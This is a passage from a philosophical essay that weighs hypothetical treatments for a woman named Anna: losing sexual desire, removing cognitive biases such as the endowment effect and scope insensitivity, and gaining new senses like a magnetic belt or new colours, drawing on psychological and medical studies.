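Yudkowsky defends sexual desire because it entangles people with one another. He was criticising a fantasy in which everyone has an artificial lover, made to suit their tastes and without any inner life. He argues that love between two people is among the most complicated things humans do. Each has to understand a mind as complex as their own, and sympathy makes each wince when the other does. He thinks human life would be simpler and poorer if people got this pleasure from something without a mind. He admits that men and women often frustrate each other, but he would rather change the desires of both a little than have the sexes separate. He also says he can't show that people who don't share this preference should follow it.

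His argument applies to Anna with some changes. She wouldn't be replacing people with machines, and the hours she spends on dates might go to her friends or her niece. But she would have one less reason to need other people, and they could no longer make her happy in that particular way. If she has a partner, the treatment would also take something from the partner, who hasn't agreed to it.

The tie seems valuable because two people care how things go for each other. Its complexity alone can't make it valuable, since Bonnie's marriage was complicated too, and so is a feud. Parents, siblings and old friends also care about each other in this way, without desire. So the argument shows that Anna would lose one valuable kind of tie, and how serious that is depends on how many others she has.

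Yudkowsky's other argument, in *Changing Emotions*, is that emotions are hard to edit. He takes the example of a man who wants to spend a week as a woman. The man's brain would need different maps of the body, habits of movement and attractions. Memories are a further problem, because he thinks of them as patterns recorded in circuits that would no longer exist in their old form. For the woman to understand what she had felt as a man, someone would have to build a brain that could work in both ways, and no such brain has ever evolved. Yudkowsky adds that emotions are among the most dangerous things to alter, since someone who makes the wrong change may not want to change back.

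A transgender woman who commented under the essay disputed the example's assumption that male and female brains differ deeply from birth, but the point about memory doesn't depend on it. After the treatment, Anna may remember crossing a continent overnight to spend one day with somebody and no longer understand why she did it.

But removing a desire may be easier than exchanging one set of desires for another. Many people lose sexual desire through ageing or illness and still recognise their past as their own, as Sophocles did. The warning about not wanting to change back is also too pessimistic here. Many people who lose their desire miss it and ask their doctors to restore it, because the wish to have a desire can remain after the desire is gone, whereas the counting pill would have removed both.

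### People who never had it and people who lost it

Bogaert (2004), in *Asexuality*, found that about 1 per cent of more than 18,000 people surveyed in Britain said they had never felt sexually attracted to anyone. Aicken, Mercer and Cassell (2013) found 0.4 per cent in a later survey of 12,110 people aged 16 to 44. That was only 79 people, some of whom were married or had children. Of these, about three-quarters of the men and two-thirds of the women thought the amount of sex they had was about right. Roughly a quarter of the men and a fifth of the women said they always enjoyed sex, so pleasure doesn't require attraction.

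Brotto and colleagues (2010) gave questionnaires to 187 members of an online asexual community and found that the men masturbated about as often as other men do, and that the members' low sexual response didn't distress them. Asexual people can also form ordinary attachments. *A test of the investment model among asexual individuals* (2022) surveyed 485 asexual people in romantic relationships, and those who were more satisfied and had invested more were more committed, as researchers usually find with other couples. Both surveys asked about attraction to other people, which is narrower than what the clinic would remove.

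Yule, Brotto and Gorzalka (2013), however, found more depression, anxiety and suicidal feeling among asexual people than among heterosexual people. Their survey couldn't separate the effects of asexuality from those of living among people who find it strange. Brotto, Yule and Gorzalka (2015) reported that asexual people were less distressed about sex than people diagnosed with low desire, but part of the difference arose because doctors give that diagnosis only to people who are distressed.

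Men with prostate cancer provide the clearest evidence about losing desire later in life. Doctors often treat the disease by cutting off testosterone, and most men treated this way lose much of their interest in sex. Dinh and colleagues (2016) examined the records of 78,552 American patients over 65. Within three years, 7.1 per cent of the treated men were diagnosed with depression, compared with 5.2 per cent of the others. But the treatment also causes hot flushes, tiredness and loss of muscle, and the men who receive it tend to be sicker than those who don't.

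To avoid the effects of cancer, Schmidt and colleagues (2004) studied 20 healthy men. They suppressed the men's testosterone for three months, restoring it by injection for one of those months. The men's interest in sex fell when testosterone was low, but their average mood hardly changed, and only a small minority developed symptoms of depression. However, the men knew that their desire would come back.

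Some men choose to lose their sexual desire. Johnson, Brett and colleagues (2007) used a website to survey 92 men who had chosen castration for reasons other than changing sex. About half said they most appreciated the control over their sexual urges, which is close to what Sophocles said. About two-thirds listed loss of libido as a side effect. The men had sought out the operation and then volunteered for the survey, so we can't infer from their answers how most men would feel.

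Medicines affect far more people. Montejo and colleagues (2001) questioned 1,022 outpatients taking antidepressants in Spain. Fifty-nine per cent had sexual problems, including loss of desire and difficulty reaching orgasm, and about 40 per cent tolerated them badly. The drugs may affect other feelings too. Opbroek and colleagues (2002) studied 15 patients with sexual problems caused by antidepressants, and 80 per cent reported being less able to cry, worry, get angry or care about other people's feelings. The study was small and included only patients who already had side effects, so little can be inferred from it about antidepressants in general. Still, Anna has a reason to ask what else her treatment would dull.

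Low desire often doesn't upset people. In a survey of 31,581 American women, Shifren and colleagues (2008) found low desire in 38.7 per cent and low desire with distress about sex in 10 per cent, or about one in four of those with low desire. Whether it upsets someone probably depends on what else she wants. A woman who has never felt attraction has usually not built a marriage or her identity around it, while one who loses it at forty remembers what it was like and may have a partner who misses it too. She may also have lost it to an illness or a drug that makes her feel worse in other ways.

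For Anna, the people who lost desire are therefore the better guide, especially the very few who were healthy and chose to lose it. Asexual people tell us more about a mind designed without desire, which would have nothing to miss. In a society of only such minds, no partner would feel rejected and nobody would think them odd, so two likely causes of unhappiness among asexual people would disappear. But the asexual people in these studies have the rest of human psychology, often including romantic love. Their lives are good evidence that a mind can do without sexual attraction, but we can't infer from them what would happen if its designer removed attachment too.

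## Which cognitive biases could be removed without loss?

The third treatment sounds like the safest of the four. Some people defend fear and desire, but nobody wants to keep making mistakes. If Anna turns down a useful medicine because she misread a probability, she loses its benefit and gains nothing. She would agree with that both before and after a treatment that stopped her from making such mistakes.

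The clinic would still have to know which of her habits are mistakes. That depends on which norms of good reasoning we use, and people don't all accept the same ones. Some habits are mistakes under any norm that anyone would defend, but others, such as the endowment effect that economists have studied using coffee mugs, are mistakes only under some norms.

### The price of a mug

In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990), Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler describe markets they ran in university classrooms. In the first, 44 students at Cornell traded tokens that the experimenters would exchange for a stated sum of money. Trading went almost exactly as economic theory predicts. The experimenters then gave every second student a mug that cost $6 in the campus bookstore. Since the seating decided who got one, about half of the 22 mugs should have been sold to students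 who valued them more. No more than four were sold in any of the four rounds of trading. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median buyer would pay between $2.25 and $2.75.

To check whether the buyers just disliked spending their own money, the experimenters added a group of "choosers", who had no mug and chose at each price between receiving a mug and receiving the cash. In that experiment the median owner valued the mug at $7.12, the median chooser at $3.12 and the median buyer at $2.87. Owners and choosers faced the same decision, since each would leave with either a mug or some money, but the owners valued the mug more than twice as highly.

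A related experiment by Knetsch makes this look like a mistake. When he gave one class of students a mug and offered to swap it for a bar of Swiss chocolate, 89 per cent kept the mug. When he gave another class the chocolate first, only 10 per cent swapped it for the mug. If the two classes were alike, about four students in five would have kept whichever object they were given.

The students had owned their mugs for only minutes, and Kahneman and colleagues say that sentimental attachment can't explain so immediate an effect. This makes it hard to defend the effect with Cohen's case for keeping existing things, which could justify attachment to what people own. Kahneman and colleagues don't think the effect is a mistake either, because the students traded the tokens sensibly and practice didn't bring buyers' and sellers' prices for the mugs together. They conclude that people weigh losses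 more heavily than equal gains, and that this is a basic feature of human preferences.

A student who refuses $5 for her mug may be correctly reporting how much she would mind losing it, but she may be wrong about how long. If her mild regret would be gone by supper, she has given up $5 to avoid a few hours of it. We can't tell from the prices people ask whether they are making this mistake.

### Many sets of values, one set of choices

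Watching the student for longer wouldn't necessarily help. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied whether a machine could work out what people want from what they do. They describe a person as a pair, a *reward* and a *planner*. The reward represents what she wants by assigning a value to each action in each situation. The planner turns a reward into behaviour, and includes all her skill and biases. A pair fits her if the planner, applied to the reward, produces exactly what she does. They assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so there is nothing left to learn by watching.

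Suppose Anna behaves like the median students in another of the mug experiments, where owners asked for $7 and choosers preferred cash above $3.50. She refuses $5 for a mug she owns, but would rather have $5 than a mug she doesn't own. At least four pairs fit this behaviour. The last column shows what she would do with her own mug if the clinic perfected her planning without changing her wants.

| What Anna wants | How she plans | Offered $5 after treatment |
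|---|---|---|
| A mug is worth $3.50 to her, whether or not she owns it | She counts losses double | She sells |
| A mug is worth $7 to her once she owns it and $3.50 before | Perfectly | She keeps it |
| The exact opposite: mugs and money are both bad for her, in the same proportions | Perfectly badly, always choosing the worst option | She sells, then gets rid of the money |
| Nothing | By fixed habit, whatever she wants | No choice is better than another |

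The third pair is the second with a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner. If Anna wanted the opposite of what she seems to want, and always picked the option worst by her own values, she would behave exactly like a perfect planner with ordinary wants. The fourth pair shows why behaviour alone can't rule out any reward. Whatever Anna wanted, a planner that ignored her wants and produced her usual behaviour would fit.

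We can't rule out the last two pairs by preferring the simplest explanation, although most people would call those pairs absurd and suggest doing so. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any pair that fits Anna can be used to generate her behaviour, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The fourth pair adds only an empty set of wants and an instruction to ignore them, so it is hardly more complicated than the behaviour and is among the simplest. The two minus signs also add very little, so we can't use simplicity to tell a sensible set of wants from its opposite.

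The sensible pair is probably more complicated than the absurd ones, because it must include how strong each of Anna's biases is in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. They acknowledge that the result depends on the programming language, since someone could design one that gives the sensible pair the shortest description. They assume a language in which simple operations like reversing a sign take only a short program. Counting running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem.

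So the clinic can't yet follow the instruction "remove the bias and keep the values". It has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, a belief about which wants are likely or what counts as roughly rational. Nobody could derive such a belief from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

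### What could the clinic assume?

Anna could tell the doctors that she likes money and quite likes mugs. Her words are also behaviour, and a woman with reversed wants and reversed planning would say the same thing. But people who buy Anna presents assume that she roughly means what she says. Armstrong and Mindermann don't despair at their result, because people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgments often agree. People must already share some normative assumptions.

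The clinic could also look at how Anna reaches her decisions. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She might make the same call to win his money or, because she is in love with him, to flatter him by letting him win. If she estimated her chances from her cards, she expected to win and wanted the money. If she estimated them from Bob's confident manner, she expected to lose and wanted to flatter him. This method works only if we can tell what each part of a person's thinking represents.

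Armstrong developed the idea in a 2019 interview on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, *AIAP*. He proposes to look for people's preferences in their mental models of the world, where they picture some outcomes as good and others as bad. He also wants any tidied-up version of someone's preferences to stay fairly close to the originals, because a perfectly consistent set of values can still be one that the person would hate.

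That is a good reply to the two absurd pairs, since Anna doesn't picture money as a misfortune. It doesn't clearly settle which of the first two is right. She pictures giving up the mug as bad, but that could reflect either a want or a bias. The clinic needs a further assumption, and a natural one is that a tendency counts as an error only if the person who has it would rather not have it once she understands how it works. This assumption justifies treating some biases, though it isn't perfectly stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values.

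### Mistakes that their owners disown

Suppose one person in a thousand has a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a false positive for 5 per cent of healthy people. Anna tests positive. How likely is she to be ill? Among a thousand people, one is ill and tests positive, and about fifty healthy people also test positive, so the chance is about one in 51, or 2 per cent. When Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys put this question to 60 students and staff at Harvard Medical School in 1978, the most common answer was 95 per cent.

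Once Anna has followed the counting, she won't defend 95 per cent as her personal way of looking at illness. She wanted to know how worried to be, and she got it wrong. Removing this kind of error doesn't look like a loss by anyone's standard, and neither does removing mistakes in adding up a bill.

It is disputed whether some other departures from the standard theory of rational choice are mistakes. In a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais, people first choose between a certain million dollars and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of one million and a 10 per cent chance of five million, and many of the same people choose the chance of five million. The second choice is the first with an 89 per cent chance of a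 million removed from both options, so on the standard theory anyone who takes the certain million should also take the 11 per cent chance. Armstrong and Mindermann report that Slovic and Tversky (1974) found that people disagreed about which answers were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing arguments. A woman who says she could never forgive herself for losing a certain million has given a reason for her choice. A clinic that "corrected" her would be taking a side in a dispute about rationality.

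Insensitivity to numbers is harder still. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and his colleagues asked people what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Hardly anyone would defend this pattern. But suppose Anna gave the first and last of these answers. The clinic could make them consistent by keeping her $80 for 2,000 birds and scaling it up, so that she would pay $8,000 for 200,000. It could also keep her $88 for 200,000 birds and scale it down, so that she would pay 88 cents for 2,000. The first change would make her care far more about birds than she does now, and the second would make her care hardly at all.

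The second result has occurred in an experiment. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) taught people that donors tend to give more to a single identified victim than to large numbers of anonymous ones. After learning this, people gave less to the single child and no more to the many, so their giving became more consistent without helping the children. Anna could reasonably accept a treatment for this bias only if she knew whether it would make her give more to the many or less to the one.

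Many people see no error in partiality. Anna would rescue her mother from a fire before she rescued two strangers. Someone who thinks morality requires equal concern for everyone may call that a bias, but Anna wouldn't disown it once it was explained to her. Bernard Williams thought that a man who needs to check that morality permits him to save his drowning wife has had "one thought too many".

Partiality affects beliefs as well as concern. Anna thinks her niece is the best singer in the class, while a stranger with a good ear might put her somewhere in the middle. The clinic may be unable to correct such beliefs without also changing the love behind them. Sarah Stroud argued in 2006 that being a good friend partly consists in interpreting your friend's conduct more charitably than an outsider would. If so, Anna would be a worse friend for weighing every accusation against her best friend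 as coolly as a juror. She might still want to lose the habit in some settings. She would be ashamed to favour her niece when judging a children's singing competition, but she would be objecting to partiality in a judge, not to all partiality.

### Does optimism keep people happy?

People also tend to be optimistic about themselves. Many would like more accurate estimates of when they will finish a job, but some psychologists have suggested that a few flattering illusions help keep people well. The most striking evidence came from a 1979 experiment by Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson, in which students pressed a button and judged how much control it gave them over a light. According to The Medical Republic's *Sorry, depression doesn’t mean you’re more realistic*, students who weren't depressed overestimated their control, while depressed students judged it better. This became known as depressive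 realism. It suggests that the third treatment could make Anna miserable by letting her see herself accurately.

That conclusion wouldn't follow even if the finding were solid, because low mood might cause the accuracy rather than result from it. The finding is also weak. *Depressive realism* (Moore and Fresco, 2012) combined 75 studies with 7,305 participants and found an overall effect of only 0.07 standard deviations. If both groups' scores follow the usual bell curve, a randomly chosen depressed person would be more realistic than a randomly chosen person without depression about 52 per cent of the time, barely more than chance.

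Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) then repeated the experiment in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, using two new samples and better measures of accuracy. In the first sample, people with more symptoms of depression overestimated their control, according to InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic*. In the second, symptoms didn't predict any particular bias. Critics have questioned whether the study was close enough to the original to count as a direct replication. Still, Moore told HealthDay (2022) that the results had undermined his own belief in the theory.

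There may also be a more mundane explanation of the original result. *Depressive Realism* (Blanco, Matute and Vadillo, 2009) proposes that depressed people press the button less often, so they see what the light does both when they press and when they don't. Someone who presses constantly never finds out that the light would have come on anyway. If this is right, depressed people do better in these experiments because they gather better evidence, not because they are better at judging it, and Anna could get the same evidence by pressing less often.

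So there is little reason to fear that accuracy would make Anna depressed, but it might make her less willing to try things. If she thinks she has an even chance of winning a solo when the true chance is one in ten, that illusion may be why she auditions. Whether she would still audition without it depends on how the optimism helped her.

### Why has natural selection left the bias in place?

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) suggest that when someone proposes to improve a human trait, we ask why humans haven't already evolved to be that way. If nobody can give a good answer, the improvement may have a hidden downside. They describe three kinds of answer that would remove this worry.

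*Changed trade-offs* arise when conditions differ from those in which humans evolved. Our ancestors needed to notice predators at the edge of their vision more than they needed to concentrate on a page, so a drug that improves concentration but narrows awareness might suit us better than it would have suited them. *Value discordance* means that people want things that natural selection doesn't favour. Contraception, for example, is useful to people who don't want as many children as possible. *Evolutionary restrictions* are limits on what natural selection can produce. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that humans might be better off without an appendix, but a smaller one gets infected more easily, so selection can't remove it gradually.

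Bostrom and Sandberg don't apply the test to optimism about oneself, but we can, by asking why humans didn't evolve to judge their own chances accurately. A changed trade-off explains only part of this. Failure used to do less harm. A hunter who overrated his chances wasted an afternoon, while a man who starts a business on the same basis today may lose his house. But a hunter who knew his true chances could have gone out whenever the likely catch was worth the effort, and he would have wasted fewer afternoons.

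Something must have made the false belief useful. The biologist Robert Trivers has argued that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others more convincingly. A man who sincerely expects to win a fight may frighten off a stronger rival. If that is why people are optimistic, Anna can give up her optimism, because she doesn't want to intimidate the other altos. That would be a case of value discordance. Alternatively, natural selection may have had no easy way to make people both accurate and brave, so inflated confidence substitutes for courage. That would be an evolutionary restriction, and the worry would go away only if the clinic could supply the courage separately. Otherwise, Anna might judge her chances accurately and never audition again.

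Both accounts are plausible, and they lead to different advice. In such cases Bostrom and Sandberg recommend weighing the probabilities, looking for more evidence, or leaving the trait alone. Anna could start with the parts of her optimism that serve no such purpose, like her belief that she can get across town in twenty minutes.

Insensitivity to numbers does better on the test, at least if the clinic corrects it upwards. Bostrom and Sandberg note that hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to about five or ten. They also suggest that stronger compassion would have been costly to those who had it, since they would have spared enemies and helped people who could never repay them. So we can see why humans didn't evolve to care a hundred times as much about a hundred times as many victims, and neither explanation gives us a reason to stay that way. (The cost might still fall on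 Anna, who would have $8,000 less to spend on herself.)

### Biases that save effort

Some apparent biases may be good ways of thinking for a mind with limited time and knowledge, as the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades. He and Daniel Goldstein asked students whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. About two-thirds of the American students correctly chose San Diego, but all of the German students did. Many of the Germans had heard of San Diego but not San Antonio, so they picked the name they knew, which worked because large cities tend to be better known. Removing this preference for the familiar would have made the German students worse at the task.

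Gigerenzer also thinks that psychologists cause some errors by how they word their questions. In experiments he published with Ulrich Hoffrage in 1995, people reasoned correctly about problems like the medical test 16 per cent of the time when given percentages and 46 per cent of the time when given counts of people. A leaflet that used counts might therefore help Anna more than a change to her brain. But more than half of the answers were wrong even with counts, so the clinic would still have many errors to correct.

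*Resource-rational analysis* makes the idea more exact by asking which way of thinking gives the best results after subtracting the value of the time and effort it takes. This may explain anchoring, in which people start from the first number that comes to mind and don't move far enough from it. Suppose Anna has to guess how many people will come to the choir's concert, and her first guess is 40 too high. Each unsold programme costs her £1. Each round of thinking halves the remaining error but takes time she values at £4, so her total cost after *n* rounds is 40/2ⁿ + 4*n* pounds. This is £40 with no thinking, £24 after one round, £18 after two, £17 after three and £18.50 after four. She should stop after three, even though her guess is still five too high. Whenever her first guess is too high, her final guess will be too high as well, and a psychologist would call this a bias.

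If the clinic made her keep thinking until the error was gone, she would print the right number of programmes but waste her evening. If it instead made thinking easier, so that each round cost £1 rather than £4, she would do best to stop after five rounds. Her error would then be just over one, so most of the bias would be gone even though no one had treated it.

Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that this approach can tell us in general which biases are errors. They grant that it might show many of them to be good use of limited computation in the environment where humans evolved. But they think it would be extremely difficult to carry out, and they object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. The objection is weaker when a person can say what her own goals are. In the concert calculation, Anna supplied the £1 and the £4 herself. Without such figures, though, someone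 could make almost any habit look sensible by choosing how much effort to assume thinking takes, just as they could fit any set of wants to the same behaviour by choosing a suitable planner.

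## What would new senses add, and could they make a life worse?

Anna's fourth treatment seems the easiest to accept because it only adds something, while the others all take something from her, whether or not it is worth keeping. With a magnetic sense she would see, hear and sing as she does now, and she would also feel which way was north when she left an unfamiliar station. If the sense bored her, she could ignore it, as people ignore the feel of their socks.

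This argument assumes that the rest of Anna's life would stay the same once she had the new sense. We can check that assumption by looking at people who gained a sense as adults. But Anna also has to judge how good the new sense would be, and she can't imagine having it.

### Knowing about a sense without having it

In "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), Thomas Nagel asked what experience is like for an animal that finds its way by shrieking and listening to the echoes. Anna can imagine hanging upside down in an attic all day and catching moths in her mouth. But that tells her only what it would be like for her to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. Studying the bat's brain wouldn't tell her either. Anyone can understand a description of nerve cells, whatever senses they have, but Nagel thought we can grasp an experience only if our point of view is similar enough to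 that of the creature having it. Some blind people detect nearby objects by the echoes of clicks or a tapping cane, and Nagel allowed that someone who knew what that was like might form a rough idea of a bat's sonar.

Frank Jackson's "Epiphenomenal Qualia" (1982) makes a similar point with a human being. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. Then she goes outside and sees something red. Jackson thought she would obviously learn something, and concluded that the physical facts aren't all the facts. Many philosophers disagree, and Jackson later changed his mind. David Lewis argued that Mary learns no new fact but gains abilities, such as recognising, remembering and imagining red. The disagreement hardly matters for Anna, because on either account Mary couldn't have imagined red beforehand,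 and people usually decide whether they would like something by imagining it.

The Norwegian vision scientist Knut Nordby was in a situation close to Mary's. He was born with achromatopsia, a condition in which the cones, the cells in the eye that detect colour, don't work. He wrote in 1990 that his thorough knowledge of the physics and physiology of colour didn't help him understand what colours were like.

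Mary can get some evidence about whether colour is worth having. She can find out that people travel to see autumn leaves and mourn the loss of colour vision after a stroke. Dougherty and his co-authors argued, against Paul, that such evidence lets people estimate the value of experiences they have never had. But the people Mary learns from have seen colours since they were babies. They can tell her that colour is good in a life built around it, but not whether it would be good for a woman who first sees it at thirty. Anna is in a worse position, because the animals that sense magnetic fields can't tell her whether the sense is worth having.

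Some kinds of addition are harder to judge than others. A Geiger counter gives its user new information through ordinary clicks, which Anna can easily imagine. Colour would give Mary a new quality of experience, and Anna can't imagine a quality that would be new to her. A boy who falls in love for the first time gains a new emotion and with it a new source of value, since he now cares about something he didn't before. With a new emotion, Anna would also face the problem she had with the counting pill, because the treatment would change the values she used to judge it.

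### A belt that points north

The closest thing to Anna's magnetic sense that people have tried at length is a belt that always vibrates on the side facing north. When the wearer faces west, it buzzes at the right hip. The cognitive scientist Peter König made it in 2004 at the University of Osnabrück. According to Nautilus, Udo Wächter wore it for six weeks in a pilot study, and afterwards he could immediately point towards his home from a town 100 miles away.

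Saskia Nagel, Carl and colleagues (2005), in *Beyond sensory substitution*, tried to create a new quality of experience with the belt. After six weeks, half of the wearers said their experience had changed in kind. Kaspar, König and colleagues (2014), in *The experience of new sensorimotor contingencies by sensory augmentation*, describe a longer study in which nine people wore the belt during all their waking hours for seven weeks and spent about an hour and a half a day walking or cycling outdoors. Five others did the same outdoor training without a belt. The researchers report that the wearers gradually stopped noticing a vibration and started noticing where things were. Eight of the nine said they had developed a new way of perceiving space, and none of the people without belts did. Wearers described objects as lined up with the points of the compass, and many felt their mental maps had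 grown.

None of this made the volunteers much better at finding their way, at least in the researchers' test. König, Schumann and colleagues (2016), in *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies*, led them along complicated paths and asked them to return to the start, and neither group improved significantly. The paths were only about 20 metres long, so the wearers may not have needed a compass. *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation* (2023) reports better results from a larger task, in which people who had trained with the belt for six weeks explored a virtual environment. The reports of changed experience are also open to doubt. The researchers chose volunteers who were highly motivated and good at introspection, and the comparison group had no belt, not even one that buzzed at random. Wearing a strange device for seven weeks and answering weekly questions about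 how space feels may well lead someone to feel that space has changed.

Even if we take the reports at face value, none of the wearers felt magnetism. They already knew what it was like to sense, without looking, that a door was behind them, and the belt let them sense north in a similar way. It seems to me that they were using touch in a new way, which enriched their existing experience of space. The same is true of people who have small magnets implanted in their fingertips. When they are near an electrical device, the magnets tug at the nerves. *The future of sensory substitution, addition, and expansion via haptic devices* reports that people describe the feeling as like touching an invisible bubble. Anna knows what it is like to touch things, so she can get some idea of how that feels.

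### New colours

The best-known attempt to add a colour sense used two adult squirrel monkeys, Sam and Dalton, which had been red-green colour-blind from birth. In 2009 Jay Neitz's team reported giving them a gene for a third cone pigment. The monkeys earned grape juice by pressing coloured dots in a grid of grey ones. Science News Explores' *Two monkeys see a more colorful world* reports that before the treatment they could pick out blue and yellow dots but had trouble with red and green, and that after about 20 weeks they could pick out all the colours. Many scientists had expected the treatment to fail because they thought the brain had to learn to use such signals early in life.

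The experiment showed that the monkeys could tell more colours apart, but not how the colours looked to them. In Saey's *Monkeys get full color vision*, the neuroscientist Melissa Saenz suggested that red and green might now look like different shades of the blue and yellow they already knew. If so, the monkeys gained information without gaining a new kind of colour experience.

A trial in Israel is more informative because people can describe what they see. *Seeing color following gene augmentation therapy in achromatopsia* (McKyton, Marks Ohana and colleagues, 2023) describes four patients who had seen only shades of grey before surgeons treated one eye with a working copy of the faulty gene. Standard tests found no colour vision afterwards. But one patient sent McKyton a photograph of a bedspread with red flowers, said that it looked as if it were glowing, and asked what colour it was.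 According to DeMarco's *Restoring color vision with gene therapy*, another said that red things seemed to be on a different level from the rest of the screen.

McKyton's team therefore designed a test in which patients looked for a red stripe among grey stripes of varying brightness, so that they could identify it only by its colour. They could find it with the treated eye but not with the other. Two of the four could detect only red, one could detect red and yellow, and one could detect red, yellow and cyan. Even then, the colour didn't stand out to them as it does to most people. When they looked for a red circle among grey ones, they took longer if there were more circles.

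This is the best evidence so far that a person can gain a new quality of experience as an adult. The woman with the bedspread is a little like Mary leaving her room, except that Mary sees the same red as everybody else, while the patient saw something fainter and had to ask its name. Medical Xpress (2023) notes that the patients had been treated one to three years before the tests, and there was little sign that their brains were learning to make better use of the signal. The seven-year-old in the study improved more than the three adults. *A demonstration of cone function plasticity after gene therapy in achromatopsia* also suggests that youth helps, though it does not guarantee a benefit. The study found strong evidence of new cone signals in the brains of two out of four treated children aged 10 to 15.

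Researchers have shown people with ordinary sight a new colour, called "olo". The eye has three types of cone, and light that stimulates the middle type, M, normally also stimulates at least one of the others. Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, mapped more than a thousand cones in each volunteer's retina, tracked the eye's movements, and aimed tiny pulses of laser light at the M cones alone. About two-thirds of the light still reached neighbouring cells. Even so, all the volunteers had to dilute olo with white before it matched the purest blue-green light available, which shows that olo lies outside the normal range of colours. Five people took part, three of them co-authors, and they saw olo in a patch about as wide as a little finger at arm's length.

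The people who saw olo called it "teal" or "green, a little blue", and gave it the highest possible rating for saturation, so it is a new shade in a familiar family. David Hume suggested in the eighteenth century that someone who had seen every shade of blue but one could imagine the missing shade. Olo lies beyond the end of the range rather than in a gap, but people who have never seen it can probably make a fair guess by thinking of a very strong teal. Fong and colleagues propose a more radical experiment, in which the laser would send signals as if some of a person's cones were of a fourth type. Some women naturally have four types, but this evidently doesn't guarantee an extra dimension of colour. When Gabriele Jordan and her colleagues tested 24 women likely to have four types in 2010, only one could reliably make the extra distinctions.

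Infrared vision, by contrast, has so far meant seeing infrared light as familiar colours. In 2025 Yuqian Ma and colleagues described contact lenses containing particles that turn near-infrared light into visible light. Wearers could see flashing infrared signals even with their eyes closed, because infrared passes through eyelids more easily than visible light does. One version turned three infrared wavelengths into red, green and blue. The lenses blurred fine detail and needed bright sources. Fu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Multispectral infrared-to-full-color upconversion expanding human vision*, describe a more sensitive device that also turns different infrared wavelengths into different visible colours. *What we can learn from nature to restore human vision* (2026) explains that injected particles, which researchers have tested in mice, work on the same principle, by producing light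 that existing cells in the eye can detect. A person who used any of these would learn a great deal about the world without seeing a new colour.

None of these experiments tried to add a new emotion or source of value. But people who gain a sense often gain new wants too, and for one man this turned out very badly.

### A man who gained sight

S.B., a patient born in 1906, lost his sight at about ten months old. After he had been blind for some fifty years, surgeons gave him corneal grafts. Gregory and Wallace (1963) studied him after the operation and reported the case in *Recovery from Early Blindness*. Before the operation, everyone thought him cheerful and rather dominant. He grew vegetables in neat rows, mended things in his shed, and went on long cycle rides with a friend's hand on his shoulder.

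The operation worked. Six months later he could recognise friends across a pub and cross roads with some confidence, and he had installed a circular saw, though the way he used it frightened visitors. But he was plainly depressed. He found the world drab, made little of films or television, and sometimes didn't bother to turn on the light at night. Workmates teased him because he couldn't read. He had taken pride in what he could do as a blind man, and now those achievements seemed small to him. Gregory and Wallace thought that he had lost more than he had gained. He died in August 1960, less than two years after the surgery.

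Sight may not have been the main cause of his depression. His wife's letters, which Gregory and Wallace reprint, describe shingles, constant pain in his arm and weeks off work. She also blamed cruelty that both of them had suffered years earlier. But she thought seeing had changed him too, because he "did not know the way people acted" until he got his sight.

Some earlier patients had reacted similarly. The surgeon Georg Joseph Beer, who restored sight to a number of people between 1783 and 1813, wrote that all of them quickly lost the serenity they had felt while blind and avoided company for a time. He suspected that their pride was hurt, since they suddenly found themselves far behind people their own age in the simplest matters. In the twentieth century, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey described a woman, H.D., who had lost her sight at three and had an operation at 27. She learned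 to get around by sight but found it so unrewarding that she eventually went back to her dark glasses and white cane.

Oliver Sacks's patient Virgil, who had been nearly blind since childhood, had cataract surgery at fifty. He struggled to make sense of what he saw, and when he later lost his sight again through illness, he seemed relieved. In *To See and Not See*, Sacks cites a 1971 estimate that doctors had recorded no more than twenty such cases of restored sight in ten centuries. With so few cases, nobody can say how often people regret gaining sight, and writers are probably more likely to publish strange and sad stories than uneventful ones.

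At least one later case went well. Mike May lost his sight at three and regained it at 46. Gregory told Web of Stories that May, unlike S.B., hadn't become depressed and was making a real success of seeing. Ione Fine and her colleagues found in 2003 that May perceived colour and movement well but had great trouble recognising faces and objects. But he was well educated and a champion blind skier, and he had a full life that didn't depend on seeing well. S.B. had a labourer's job, and once he could see, he realised how much better it might have been.

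Smaller additions have caused less trouble. *Gene Therapy for Achromatopsia* describes a trial in which only six of 23 patients responded positively on tests of colour vision, but 21 did on questionnaires about vision and quality of life, though people who have had eye surgery may want to believe it helped. The north-pointing belt also seems to help blind people. *Impact of a Vibrotactile Belt on Emotionally Challenging Everyday Situations* reports that eleven who wore it for seven weeks felt more confident and less uncomfortable when they went out. In both cases the new information helped people do things they already did, and nobody expected them to start living differently.

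### How can an addition cost anything?

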